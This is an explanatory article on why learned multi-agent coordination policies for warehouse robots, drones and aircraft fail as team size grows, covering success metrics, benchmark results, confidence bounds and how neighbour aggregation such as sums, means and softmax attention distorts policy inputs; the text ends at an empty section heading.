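# How learned multi-agent coordination fails when there are more agents than in training

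## What a learned coordination policy is and why its team size changes

A learned coordination policy is a rule, learned through training, that maps what each agent observes to its next action so that a team of agents, such as robots, drones or vehicles, can do a task together. Suppose an engineer trains a policy in simulation with four warehouse robots until all four reliably carry shelves to workstations without hitting anything. The warehouse then gets busier, so the operator buys four more robots and the engineer copies the same policy onto all eight. The policy runs on every robot, but its success with four doesn't guarantee that eight can get through the same aisles. They may collide, block each other or fail to finish on time.

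At each time step, a robot receives an observation from its sensors and radio, such as its own position and heading, the direction of its goal, and the positions of nearby robots. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action such as driving forward one cell, turning or waiting. All the robots act, the state of the warehouse changes, and the cycle repeats. *Scaling Swarm Coordination with GNNs* (Aguzzi, Domini and colleagues, 2025) describes one cycle as a chain from the state of the whole team to N local observations, then to N actions, then to the next state, where N is the number of agents. The policy handles one agent's observation at a time, so an engineer can change N without changing the policy.

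Training also needs a score. After each step every agent receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to what just happened, perhaps a small plus for getting closer to the goal and a large minus for a crash. An episode is one run of the task, from the starting positions to success, collision or a time limit of H steps. Aguzzi and colleagues add up the rewards of all agents over all steps:

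G = Σₜ Σᵢ rᵢ(t), with t running over the H steps and i over the N agents.

Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator, then searches for the policy with the highest expected G. Because the sum covers the whole team, a robot that gives way can raise the total even though it reaches its own goal later. The time limit also keeps a jammed team from stalling training, because without it the episode would never end.

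### One policy, many copies

All eight robots in the example run the same network with the same weights. They behave differently because each feeds the network a different observation. Sharing weights makes sense when the robots are alike, and it lets every robot's trips provide training data for the one policy.

*Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 120 papers and describes the main other ways to organise a team. A central controller could take in every observation and choose every action, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five possible actions, four robots have 625 joint actions and eight have 390,625. Alternatively, each robot could learn alone and treat the others as part of its surroundings, but those surroundings keep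 changing because the others are learning too.

Centralised training with decentralised execution is the usual compromise. During training, the learning algorithm uses information from the whole team. In the method of Aguzzi and colleagues, it draws its examples from a central buffer that stores the observations, actions and rewards of all agents. In operation, each robot acts without the buffer, using only its own observation and whatever its neighbours send it. It therefore cannot directly observe the team's size, and when four more robots join, its input changes only through what comes within its range.

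The copying works only if the network can accept the new input. An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, so one with three slots for "the other three robots" cannot take in seven. Designers commonly avoid this problem by feeding in only a fixed number of nearest neighbours. For example, *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes a suite of warehouse traffic models, including a robot-centric model that takes input from the 30 nearest robots, however many are on the floor.

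A graph neural network can take any number of neighbours. It represents robots as points and draws lines between those in range of each other. Each neighbour contributes a list of numbers (a vector), and the network combines these vectors by sum, mean or maximum. The result has the same length for two neighbours as for twenty. Attention achieves something similar by computing a weight for each of the other robots and then taking a weighted average of their vectors. DeepFleet's robot-floor model uses attention, and according to Amazon Robotics it generalises to any number of robots and any floor size.

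A policy that accepts more robots does not necessarily coordinate them well, and each of these devices can introduce errors. Aguzzi and colleagues trained a graph-based policy with ten agents and ran it with up to 29. The larger teams still functioned without retraining, but their final distance from the goal grew steadily from 15 agents to 29, and performance declined faster beyond about 20.

Operators still have good reasons to want the copying to work. Larger teams take more computation to train, because each extra agent adds observations and actions to simulate at each step and more encounters for the policy to learn from. Aguzzi and colleagues call retraining for each possible agent count computationally prohibitive, and impractical where the count keeps changing, as when drones drop out with flat batteries. Fleets also grow over the years. Amazon started in 2012 with a single type of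 shelf-moving robot and in 2025 announced its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. That total doesn't show how many robots any one floor gained, which is the relevant number for a policy running there.

### Team size, density and neighbour count

"More robots" can mean an increase in team size, density or neighbour count. Team size is the number of agents. Density is the number of agents per unit of free space. Neighbour count is how many other agents one agent senses or hears from at a given moment. Doubling the number of robots in the same hall doubles the density, but the density stays the same if the floor area doubles too.

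The neighbour count follows neither of them exactly. If N robots stand at random on a free area A, and each senses others within a radius r, the average robot has about (N − 1) × πr² / A neighbours, ignoring the walls. For a sensing radius of 5 metres this gives:

| Situation | Robots | Free floor | Density | Average neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hall | 4 | 400 m² | 1 per 100 m² | 0.6 |
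| Same hall, more robots | 8 | 400 m² | 2 per 100 m² | 1.4 |
| Larger hall, more robots | 8 | 800 m² | 1 per 100 m² | 0.7 |

In the same hall, the neighbour count more than doubles, because a robot doesn't count itself and so goes from three possible neighbours to seven. In the larger hall, the count barely changes. An engineer can also change it without adding robots, since doubling the sensing radius roughly quadruples the count until the sensing range reaches the walls. If the policy always reads a fixed number of nearest robots, adding robots to the same hall brings those neighbours closer but doesn't change their number.

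Dividing the number of robots by the area of the building can miss congestion, though. Amazon Robotics distinguishes storage floors, where the stored shelves squeeze traffic into narrow lanes, from sortation floors, where robots drop packages into chutes and a spike in demand for a few chutes can cause congestion. The average would miss the first problem because it ignores how much of the floor is free, and the second because one corner can jam even when the overall density is low.

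Geng and colleagues make the related point that difficulty in general depends partly on how much the agents' actions affect one another, and that the number of agents is a poor guide to it. Some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale than others with many. For warehouses, Han Zheng of MIT singles out density, saying in MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* (2026) that traditional planning algorithms quickly break down when it rises.

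Adding robots to a fixed map usually raises team size, density and neighbour count together, so a drop in success can't be attributed to any one of them. Enlarging the map to keep density constant isolates the effect of team size better, but it also makes trips longer. In a hall of the same shape with twice the area, a typical trip is about 1.4 times as long, which may lower success if the time limit stays the same.

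### Collision, timeout, deadlock and livelock

A collision is contact between an agent and another agent or an obstacle. In grid simulations, it usually means that two robots try to occupy the same cell, which some simulators prevent. When DeepFleet's robot-centric model simulates future traffic, each robot must reserve the locations it will pass through and wait if one is already taken. A poor choice of action then causes a delay rather than a recorded collision. In a real warehouse, congestion or a collision may force a firm to shut down the entire building for hours while people resolve the problem, according to MIT News.

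An episode is a timeout if it ends at the time limit before every agent has reached its goal, even if only one agent out of eight has not.

In a deadlock, agents stand still because each waits for another to move. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide will deadlock if neither backs out. In a livelock, agents keep moving, usually back and forth, without getting closer to finishing. The same two robots might both reverse, find the aisle clear, and drive in again.

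Deadlock and livelock usually appear in published results as timeouts, because the simulator records only that the time limit has passed. But a timeout doesn't necessarily mean that agents were stuck, since a slow queue that would have cleared a minute later also produces one.

Robots in a working warehouse get new tasks as soon as they finish the old ones, so there are no episodes, and a deadlock instead lowers throughput, the number of deliveries per hour. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) compared learned strategies for handling deadlocks with hand-written rules. The learned strategies did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly with centralised training and decentralised execution. In simple layouts, or with plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation. Operators therefore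 have the most reason to use a learned policy on crowded floors, which are also where a few extra robots are hardest to accommodate.

### Forecasting a fleet and steering it

DeepFleet is the largest public example of machine learning applied to a robot fleet, but its models predict the robots' movements rather than coordinate them. Amazon Robotics trained the models on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots. It then had each model predict traffic 60 seconds ahead and compared the result with what the robots had done, using seven days of held-out data from seven warehouse floors. One measure was the share of time that robots lose to traffic. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would have taken 80 had the robots been able to pass through each other, that share is 20 percent. The robot-centric model's relative error on this measure was 3.4 percent, compared with 187 percent for a model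 that treated the floor as an image.

DeepFleet's robot-centric model forecasts robot traffic, but it has the same form as a coordination policy. It reads a robot's surroundings, outputs that robot's next action, and runs in identical copies for every robot on the floor. Its outputs move robots only in a simulated warehouse, so an error makes the forecast wrong, whereas an error in a controller's output would misdirect a real robot. The training differs too, because the model learned to imitate recorded traffic without any reward for deliveries.

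Amazon uses a learned model to forecast the traffic of its robots, even though it already has their control software. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, while a learned model can quickly estimate how traffic will play out.

Amazon's descriptions of what DeepFleet does today differ. In its announcement, Amazon wrote that the technology "will coordinate" robots across its network and improve their travel time by 10 percent. Amazon Science states that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, with a 10 percent gain in efficiency, but ends by describing congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. Amazon doesn't explain on either page how it measured the 10 percent.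 The research paper tests only prediction and describes the warehouse applications as work in progress. The safest reading is that forecasts now inform some decisions about the fleet, and that nobody has published evidence that DeepFleet controls the robots.

A patent that Amazon received on 10 November 2026 comes much closer to learned control. Its abstract and first claim, which Nebula reproduces in *Amazon patents robot coordination using machine learning*, describe a system in which a central computer gives each robot a destination and a trained model plans the path from that robot's sensor data. The training data are simulated trajectories that minimise a joint loss, a single penalty score computed over the whole set of robots. The model therefore uses team-wide information in training and local information in operation, as in the example with eight robots. The patent doesn't show that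 any warehouse uses the system.

Researchers at MIT and the warehouse-automation firm Symbotic used learning for less of the job. In the system that MIT News described in March 2026, a neural network learns which robots should have priority, and a conventional planning algorithm then plans how each one moves. In simulated warehouses, the system delivered about 25 percent more packages per robot than the methods the team compared it with, and it adapted to different numbers of robots. It is "still far away from real-world deployment", according to the article, and the researchers plan to scale it up to thousands of robots but have not yet done so. Amazon is also still working on planning without a learned policy. In *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots*, Khan (2026) treats fleet routing as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least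 cost, and claims near-optimal routes at the scale of a fulfilment centre.

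## How failures are counted and compared across team sizes

Suppose the engineer in the warehouse example tests the policy in simulation, and the share of episodes in which every robot arrives without a collision falls from 92 percent with four robots to 85 percent with eight. Each robot may be doing as well as before, even though the policy looks worse with eight.

### Team success and per-agent success

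The team success rate is the share of episodes in which every agent reaches its goal without a collision. The per-agent success rate is the share of individual agents that do so. If each of N agents succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

team success rate = pᴺ

At p = 0.98, that gives a team success rate of 92 percent for four robots, 85 percent for eight and 13 percent for 100. Each robot is equally reliable in all three cases, but a larger team has more robots that could fail. To keep team success at 92 percent, the engineer would have to cut each robot's failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent with eight robots and to about 0.08 percent with 100.

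A drop in team success therefore points to a worse policy only if it is larger than the formula pᴺ predicts. Real teams often depart from this baseline because their failures are linked. For example, a collision between two robots counts as two failures, and a robot stuck in a single-lane aisle holds up every robot behind it. Linked failures are concentrated in fewer episodes, so more episodes have no failures and team success is higher than pᴺ.

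If 2 percent of robot runs fail across 100 episodes with eight robots each, there are 16 failures in 800 runs. Team success, the share of episodes in which no robot fails, depends on how those failures are spread. It is 84 percent if every failure happens in a different episode, 92 percent if the failures come from eight two-robot collisions in separate episodes, and 98 percent if the whole team jams in two episodes. In general, for N robots with an individual success rate of p, team success lies between p and the larger of 0 and 1 − N(1 − p). For 100 robots at p = 0.98, that range is 0 to 98 percent. Nobody can work out one rate from the other without knowing how the failures cluster, so it's better to publish both.

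The value of p can also change with N, because each robot meets more others in a larger team. A test across team sizes is meant to detect this change.

### What the POGEMA benchmark measures

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) presents a public benchmark for multi-agent pathfinding, in which every agent on a grid must reach its own goal without collisions. Each agent observes only a square window around itself. The benchmark has six sets of maps and 3,376 episodes. The maps range from 5 × 5 puzzles with two to four agents to pieces of city maps with up to 256 agents, and include a 33 × 46-cell warehouse with 32 to 192 agents.

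POGEMA gives each method six scores. Three of them, performance, cooperation and out-of-distribution, compare the agents' total travel time with that of the best method, each on a different set of maps. An episode scores zero on these if any agent fails to reach its goal. The pathfinding score uses a single agent on a large map. The scalability score measures only how computing time grows with the number of agents, so a method can score well on it while failing every episode with the largest team.

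The coordination score is

1 − collisions / (agents × time steps)

Agents never collide in POGEMA, because the simulator turns any colliding move into a wait. The score instead counts attempted collisions, including attempts to move into a wall. With 64 agents and 128 steps, the denominator is 8,192, so 80 attempted collisions still give a score of 0.99.

*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2026) is a benchmark with continuous motion, which POGEMA lacks, and it keeps the same formula. On its random maps, two learned methods had perfect coordination scores of 1.000 but brought only 41 percent and 12 percent of agents to their goals. Agents that stay still don't hit anything, so the coordination score means little without a success rate. The success rates also need care, because Pshenitsyn and colleagues count an agent as successful if it is at its goal when the episode ends, even if it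 hit something on the way.

POGEMA's standard scores also don't distinguish deadlocks and livelocks from slow queues, which would take a rule applied to the agents' movements over time.

The benchmark does allow a real decline to be checked against pᴺ. In *RAILGUN*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a single neural network that reads the whole map and chooses an action for every cell, unlike a policy that runs as a separate copy on each robot. They trained it on mazes with 16 to 128 agents, using paths from LaCAM, a conventional centralized planner. The table shows their results on the POGEMA warehouse map. The third column assumes that each robot stays as reliable as it was in the 64-robot test and that robots fail independently. The last two columns divide the total travel time by the number of robots.

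| Robots | RAILGUN team success | Predicted from the 64-robot result | RAILGUN steps per robot | LaCAM steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 36 | 31 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 44 | 31 |
| 96 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 56 | 31 |
| 128 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 70 | 32 |
| 160 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 80 | 32 |
| 192 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 89 | 33 |

The extra chances to fail with more robots would have lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points, but RAILGUN's fell almost to zero. Its average travel time also doubled between 64 and 192 robots, so the network itself was performing worse. LaCAM solved every episode at every team size, so the map was solvable even with the most robots. RAILGUN still had the highest scalability score of all the methods, because its computing time depends on map size and hardly at all on the number of robots.

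Team success also can't distinguish between methods that both score zero. With 192 robots, this happened to RAILGUN and IQL, a simpler method in which each agent learns independently. IQL's robots averaged nearly 128 steps, the time limit, which suggests that almost none arrived. RAILGUN's averaged 89, so many must have arrived well before the end. Tang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern on the city maps, where a learned method called DCC had lower team success than RAILGUN but a shorter total travel time. They concluded that only a few of DCC's agents failed to reach their goals.

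### Area, time limit, goals and retraining

A fixed-area test adds agents to the same map, while a fixed-density test enlarges the map in proportion to the team. POGEMA's team-size comparisons are fixed-area. On its smallest random maps, which have 17 × 17 cells, going from 8 to 64 agents raises the share of cells with an agent in them from 3 to 22 percent, and the share is higher still if obstacles are excluded. RAILGUN's decline therefore shows that it can't handle a crowded warehouse, but not whether it could handle 192 robots in a warehouse six times the size. An operator adding robots to an existing building needs the fixed-area result, while one opening a larger building with the same spacing needs the fixed-density result. POGEMA's map generator could produce a fixed-density series, but the standard set doesn't contain one.

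The time limit has to suit the test design. On the warehouse map, LaCAM's last robot arrives at step 55 on average with 32 robots and at step 64 with 192, so the fixed limit of 128 steps is at least twice what a good planner needs. But trips get longer on a larger floor. In a warehouse with six times the area, the 55 steps would become about 135 (55 × √6), and even a perfect policy would time out. A fixed-density test therefore needs a limit that grows with the trips, such as a set multiple of the planner's time on the same map. Longer episodes also give each robot more time to collide, so it makes sense to count collisions per robot-hour as well as per episode.

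A fixed step limit can also cause slow teams to be counted as failures. With 128 robots, RAILGUN's last robot arrived at step 124 on average, with unfinished episodes counted as 128. Some of the failed episodes might have succeeded by step 150, while others might never have finished. The engineer could tell them apart by running the failed episodes for longer.

In *Spatially Grouped Curriculum Learning for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Phan and Koenig (2026) kept the time limit and shortened the trips instead. They trained policies with 64 agents on 64 × 64 maps and tested them with more agents on a video-game map and a map of Paris. They used a version of LaCAM to place the goals closer to the starting positions, so that agents could reach them within the 256 steps allowed. This removes distance as a reason for failure. Shorter trips probably also make coordination easier, since they cross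 fewer other agents' paths, so the results may not hold for agents that have to cross the whole map.

The arrangement of goals matters even when trips are equally long. Random goals spread the traffic out, whereas robots that swap places across a room all meet in the middle. What happens to agents after they arrive also matters. POGEMA can remove them or leave them on their goals, where they become obstacles, and a larger team creates more of these obstacles.

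Finally, researchers need to state whether they retrained the policy for each team size. Testing a policy with eight agents after training it with four shows how well the training carries over, while training and testing with eight shows how hard the task is at that size. If both policies do equally badly, the smaller training team didn't cause the failure.

Published comparisons often mix the two. For POGEMA, Skrynnik and colleagues trained several of the methods themselves on small mazes with only eight agents, because training with many agents had given very poor results. They then tested those policies with up to 256 agents. For other methods, they used models that the original developers had already trained. RAILGUN, by contrast, was trained with up to 128 agents, which may explain part of its lead. The middle tier of the CAMAR benchmark changes both the number of agents and the obstacles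 from those used in training, so a drop in performance there could come from either change or both.

Phan and Koenig retrained every method they compared from scratch because earlier models had seen different maps and numbers of agents. One of these methods was SCRIMP, in which agents communicate. With the original developers' model, SCRIMP solved 83 percent of the POGEMA warehouse episodes with 32 agents. Phan and Koenig left out the parts that rely on conventional search and trained it for 20,000 episodes, and their version never brought even half the agents to their goals. The two results can't be compared, because the maps and team sizes also differed.

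### Trained with four agents, tested with eight

Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, trained a policy with only four agents and ran it with six and eight without retraining. The agents are simulated round robots moving on a plane. Each observes its own goal, preferred speed and size, and its nearest neighbour's position and velocity. It also receives learned messages from all the other agents, which it combines by attention. The policy learned by imitating CADRL, an older learned policy that has access to every agent's state.

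The table gives per-agent rates when all agents cooperate. The variants without communication or without one of the two extra training objectives show what each part contributes.

| Method | Success, 4 agents | Success, 8 agents | Collisions, 4 agents | Collisions, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| No communication | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| No objective for predicting the next observation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
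| No objective for acting without messages | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Plain imitation | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Plain imitation with communication | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CADRL | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full method's collision rate doubles when the team grows from four agents to eight, but this is no evidence that the policy handles each encounter worse. Each agent now has seven others to collide with instead of three. If the risk per partner had stayed the same, the collision rate would have risen from 3 percent to about 7 percent, slightly more than the 6 percent that Koirala and Campbell measured.

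An operator could still find the result unacceptable. If agents failed independently, per-agent success rates of 0.97 and 0.92 would mean that every agent succeeded in 89 percent of runs with four agents and only 51 percent with eight. The true figures are probably higher, because a collision makes two agents fail together, but Koirala and Campbell report only per-agent rates.

The full method's success and collision rates add up to 1.00 with four agents and 0.98 with eight. The missing 2 percent may be agents that neither collided nor arrived. CADRL has the same gap with eight agents and no collisions, so some agents may have run out of time. But the full method's reported standard deviation is 0.02 on both rates, so its gap could easily be noise.

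The way episodes end makes the gap harder to interpret. According to the paper, an episode stops as soon as there is a collision. If so, agents that had neither collided nor arrived by then would not count toward either rate. Yet the two rates add up to 1.00 for every method with four agents, so the other agents probably carried on after a collision.

It's also unclear how much harder the eight-agent scenes are. Without communication, the success rate rises from 0.31 to 0.52 with eight agents, and three other variants also improve. Only the full method, plain imitation and CADRL do worse. Extra agents alone shouldn't make a policy better, so the two sets of scenes probably differ in other ways, such as where the agents start and how often their paths cross. Koirala and Campbell call the larger scenes denser but don't give the size of the arena, so it's unclear whether the area stayed fixed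 as agents were added.

In another version, two agents ignored everyone else. The full method's success rate was nearly the same with four agents (0.80) as with eight (0.79). However, the two uncooperative agents made up half of the team of four and only a quarter of the team of eight, and this smaller share may have offset the effect of adding agents.

All these rates come from 10 test scenarios and 4 random seeds. If every seed ran every scenario, there were 40 episodes per team size, with 160 agent runs at four agents and 320 at eight. A collision rate of 3 percent then means about five agents collided, in two or three collisions, and 6 percent means about 19 agents, in about ten collisions. The doubling is therefore based on roughly a dozen collisions in total. These counts fit the explanation based on partners, because collisions per episode rose about fourfold while the number of pairs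 that could collide grew from 6 to 28. But a dozen collisions are too few to rule out a moderate rise or fall in the risk per encounter.

### When no collision occurs in testing

CADRL's collision rate of 0.00 doesn't mean that it never collides. If the true probability of a collision in an episode is c, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on c is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

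(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives c ≈ 3/n for large n.

If no collisions occur in 100 episodes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 3 percent, and with 40 episodes it is 7 percent. CADRL's results all have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that its four seeds replayed the same 10 scenarios. If so, a collision-free result for CADRL rests on only 10 distinct episodes, and the bound is 26 percent.

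By the same calculation, the team success rate of 1.00 with 32 robots in the RAILGUN table is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3 percent, because POGEMA runs 128 episodes for each team size on the warehouse map. Pshenitsyn and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per task, which lowers the upper bound for an event that is never observed to 0.3 percent.

An engineer needs about 3,000 collision-free episodes to show that collisions happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If one collision occurs, the total needed rises to about 4,700. The episodes also have to be independent and resemble the robots' working conditions, since 3,000 runs from similar starting positions would show little about how often robots collide elsewhere on the floor.

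Counting agents instead of episodes makes the sample look bigger than it is. A hundred episodes with eight robots and no failures contain 800 robot runs without a failure, and using 800 in the formula would give an upper bound of 0.4 percent on the failure rate per robot. That bound would be valid only if robots in the same episode failed independently, but a collision makes two robots fail together.

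Seeing no failures with four robots also doesn't bound the failure rate with eight, unless the engineer can show that the risk doesn't grow with the team. Testing every team size from four to ten separately, at 3,000 episodes each, takes 21,000 episodes. At two minutes per episode, that is 700 hours of driving, which is feasible in a simulator but hard to do in a working warehouse.

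## How extra agents change each policy's input and lead to collisions

When the warehouse team grows from four robots to eight, each robot's network stays the same but receives inputs that were rare or impossible in training. In the 400 m² hall, with a 5-metre sensing radius and robots at random positions, a robot in a team of four has all three others in range less than 1 percent of the time. In a team of eight, it has three or more neighbours in range about 14 percent of the time, and four or more, which could never happen in training, about 3 percent of the time. Crowding is probably more common than this because robots also bunch up in aisles and at workstations.

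If robots never have four neighbours at once during training, nothing in training constrains the network's output for that case. The kind of error depends on how the network combines information about the neighbours.

### Fixed slots

If a policy's input includes only a fixed number of nearest agents, any agent farther away has no effect on the robot's action. Suppose the input includes three agents, and three other robots are driving beside and behind the robot, each about a metre away and harmless. A fourth approaches head-on, closing at 2 metres per second. The robots are 0.6 metres wide, so two of them touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. If the input included the fourth robot from 5 metres away, the policy would have 2.2 seconds to react. But the input includes it only once it is closer than one of the other three, at about a metre, which leaves about 0.2 seconds.

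*Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) describes a milder case, in which six simulated agents swapped places and each considered only its three nearest neighbours. One agent held its course until another became one of its nearest three, and then had to make an escape manoeuvre.

Distance is also only a rough guide to danger. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) tried two ways of filling four input slots for unmanned aircraft. One used the four closest aircraft, and the other the closest aircraft in each of four 90-degree sectors. With sectors, a cluster on one side can't crowd out an aircraft approaching from the other. However, a second aircraft in the same sector gets no slot, and more slots stay empty.

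Adding more input slots than the training team needs doesn't solve the problem. Designers usually fill empty slots with zeros. During training, the adjustment to each first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights for a slot that always holds zeros stay at their random starting values. If a network has seven slots for teammates but trains with four robots, four slots stay empty throughout training. When the team grows to eight, the untrained weights for those slots process data about real robots.

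Some policies take raw sensor readings instead of having a slot for each neighbour. In *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) fed range-sensor readings into the network and tested it with up to 100 robots. The input has the same length however many robots are nearby, but a crowd still changes the readings because more of them are short and the nearest robots hide the ones behind.

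### Sums, means and maxima

Networks that accept any number of neighbours mostly share one form, which *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) gives for sums, means and maxima side by side:

output = σ( combine ρ(xᵢ) over all neighbours i )

Here xᵢ is the information about neighbour i, ρ is a small network that turns it into a vector, and σ is another network that turns the combined vector into the output. When neighbours arrive, the combined vector that σ receives changes, but ρ and σ stay the same.

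For example, ρ might give each neighbour a single danger value, 1 if it is urgent and 0.1 if it is harmless. The table shows what σ would then receive. The last column uses softmax attention, with the urgent neighbour's attention score 3 higher than each of the others.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, one urgent | 1.3 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 4, none urgent | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
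| 16, one urgent | 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 16, none urgent | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 64, one urgent | 7.3 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 64, none urgent | 6.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Sums grow with the number of neighbours. Sixteen harmless neighbours add up to 1.6, which is more than the 1.3 from a group of four that includes an urgent one. A policy that learned to brake at 1.3 would therefore brake unnecessarily among the sixteen. An input of 7.3 is so far outside the training range that the policy could output almost any action.

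Many mild threats can also outweigh a severe one. Li and colleagues start from a table of values for an encounter with a single intruder, meaning another aircraft within sensing range. With several intruders, each possible turn gets one value per intruder, and the system has to combine them. Suppose it adds them. Turning left is worth −100 against an urgent intruder and 0 against each mild one, while turning right is worth −10 against the urgent intruder and −20 against each mild one. With four mild intruders, the totals are −100 for left and −90 for right, so the aircraft turns right, away from the urgent intruder. A fifth lowers the total for right to −110, and the aircraft turns left into danger. If the system instead takes the lowest value for each turn, it compares −100 with −20 and turns right however many mild intruders there are. Li and colleagues chose the minimum because earlier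 work had found it safer than the sum.

Padding the input with empty entries can also distort a sum. According to *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026), a sum-based rule stays exact under padding only if an empty entry contributes zero. Most networks add a constant to their inputs, so an empty entry can act like an extra neighbour unless the designer masks it out.

Averaging over neighbours keeps the policy's input within the trained range but dilutes the effect of an urgent neighbour. In the table, one urgent neighbour among 64 raises the mean only from 0.10 to 0.11. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this problem in drones. A close, fast drone should influence a neighbour's flight more than a distant, stationary one, but a plain average gives them equal weight. The average is also the same for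 two neighbours as for twenty if the mix is the same, so the policy has no basis for slowing down in a crowd.

*Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* shows that a mean-based rule carries over exactly to any number of inputs if the average stays the same. But the guarantee also assumes that the correct answer follows the same rule at every size. In collision avoidance, the correct action usually depends on the most urgent neighbour, and averaging over a larger crowd obscures that neighbour.

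The maximum looks perfect in the table because each neighbour has only one value, but real networks use vectors and take the maximum of each entry separately. Suppose one entry stands for closeness and another for approach speed. If one neighbour is close but moving away, and another is distant but approaching fast, the combined vector describes a nonexistent neighbour that is both close and approaching fast. Larger crowds also push every entry towards its upper limit. If the entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average maximum is n/(n + 1), or 0.80 for four neighbours and 0.98 for 64. The policy may then treat every large crowd as an emergency.

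Designers don't always choose between these methods deliberately, because the standard layer they pick determines the method. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) list a sum for GIN, a mean for one version of GraphSAGE, and softmax attention for GAT.

The way a policy represents its neighbours can affect how well it handles a different number of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) compared several representations and tested each policy with agent counts it had not trained with. With all but two of the representations, fuel use kept rising as the number of spacecraft grew. One of the two exceptions gave the most detail about the other spacecraft's positions. None of the policies succeeded every time when a spacecraft was alone, so having too few neighbours can also take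 a network outside its training data.

### Softmax attention

Attention is supposed to prevent dilution by giving important neighbours more weight. The network computes a score eᵢ for each neighbour, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(eᵢ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/θ)

Lowering the temperature θ makes the weights more uneven, so the highest score dominates more strongly. The drone paper used attention for this purpose and computed each neighbour's weight from its relative position and velocity.

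However, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax can't keep its focus on one item as the number of items grows. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between fixed limits m and M. With n items, every weight then satisfies

(1/n) × exp(−(M − m)/θ) ≤ wᵢ ≤ (1/n) × exp((M − m)/θ)

The numerator of the softmax is at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ), which gives the upper bound on each weight. Swapping m and M gives the lower bound. Every weight, including that of the most important item, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

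The assumption is reasonable for robots because a sensed neighbour can't be further away than the sensing range and can't exceed the maximum speed. A network with fixed weights can therefore only produce scores within certain limits.

Suppose one urgent neighbour scores 3 above all the others and the temperature is 1. Its weight is

e³ / (e³ + n − 1)

which is 0.87 for n = 4, 0.57 for n = 16 and 0.24 for n = 64. This shows dilution, but it doesn't show that a collision must follow. The later layers may still respond to the weaker signal, and the neighbour's score may rise as it gets closer.

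The urgent neighbour keeps more than half the weight until the number of other neighbours exceeds e raised to the gap between its score and theirs. That threshold is about 20 for a gap of 3 and about 400 for a gap of 6. In two language models that Veličković and colleagues examined, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. If a coordination policy had a gap that large, the urgent neighbour would lose little weight to the few dozen others that a robot might sense. An engineer can measure the gap by recording the scores in crowded scenes.

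Accuracy also declined gradually in a simple experiment. Veličković and colleagues trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 94.3 percent with 64, 81.3 percent with 256 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Robots are much more likely to face a fourfold increase, from 16 to 64, than a thousandfold one. But about four extra errors in every hundred decisions could be serious for a robot that makes several decisions per second.

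Lowering the temperature when the weights become too even helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 94.3 to 94.5 percent with 64 items and from 53.8 to 57.7 percent with 1,024. A temperature of zero gives all the weight to the highest-scoring item, which is sometimes the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues also suggest weights that don't have to add up to 1. This removes the dilution but makes items harder to rank, and it could bring back the growing totals of a plain sum. Attention could also be limited to a few neighbours. This fits with *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems* (2024), which found that learned policies benefit from small neighbourhoods whatever the team size.

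### Graph networks that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

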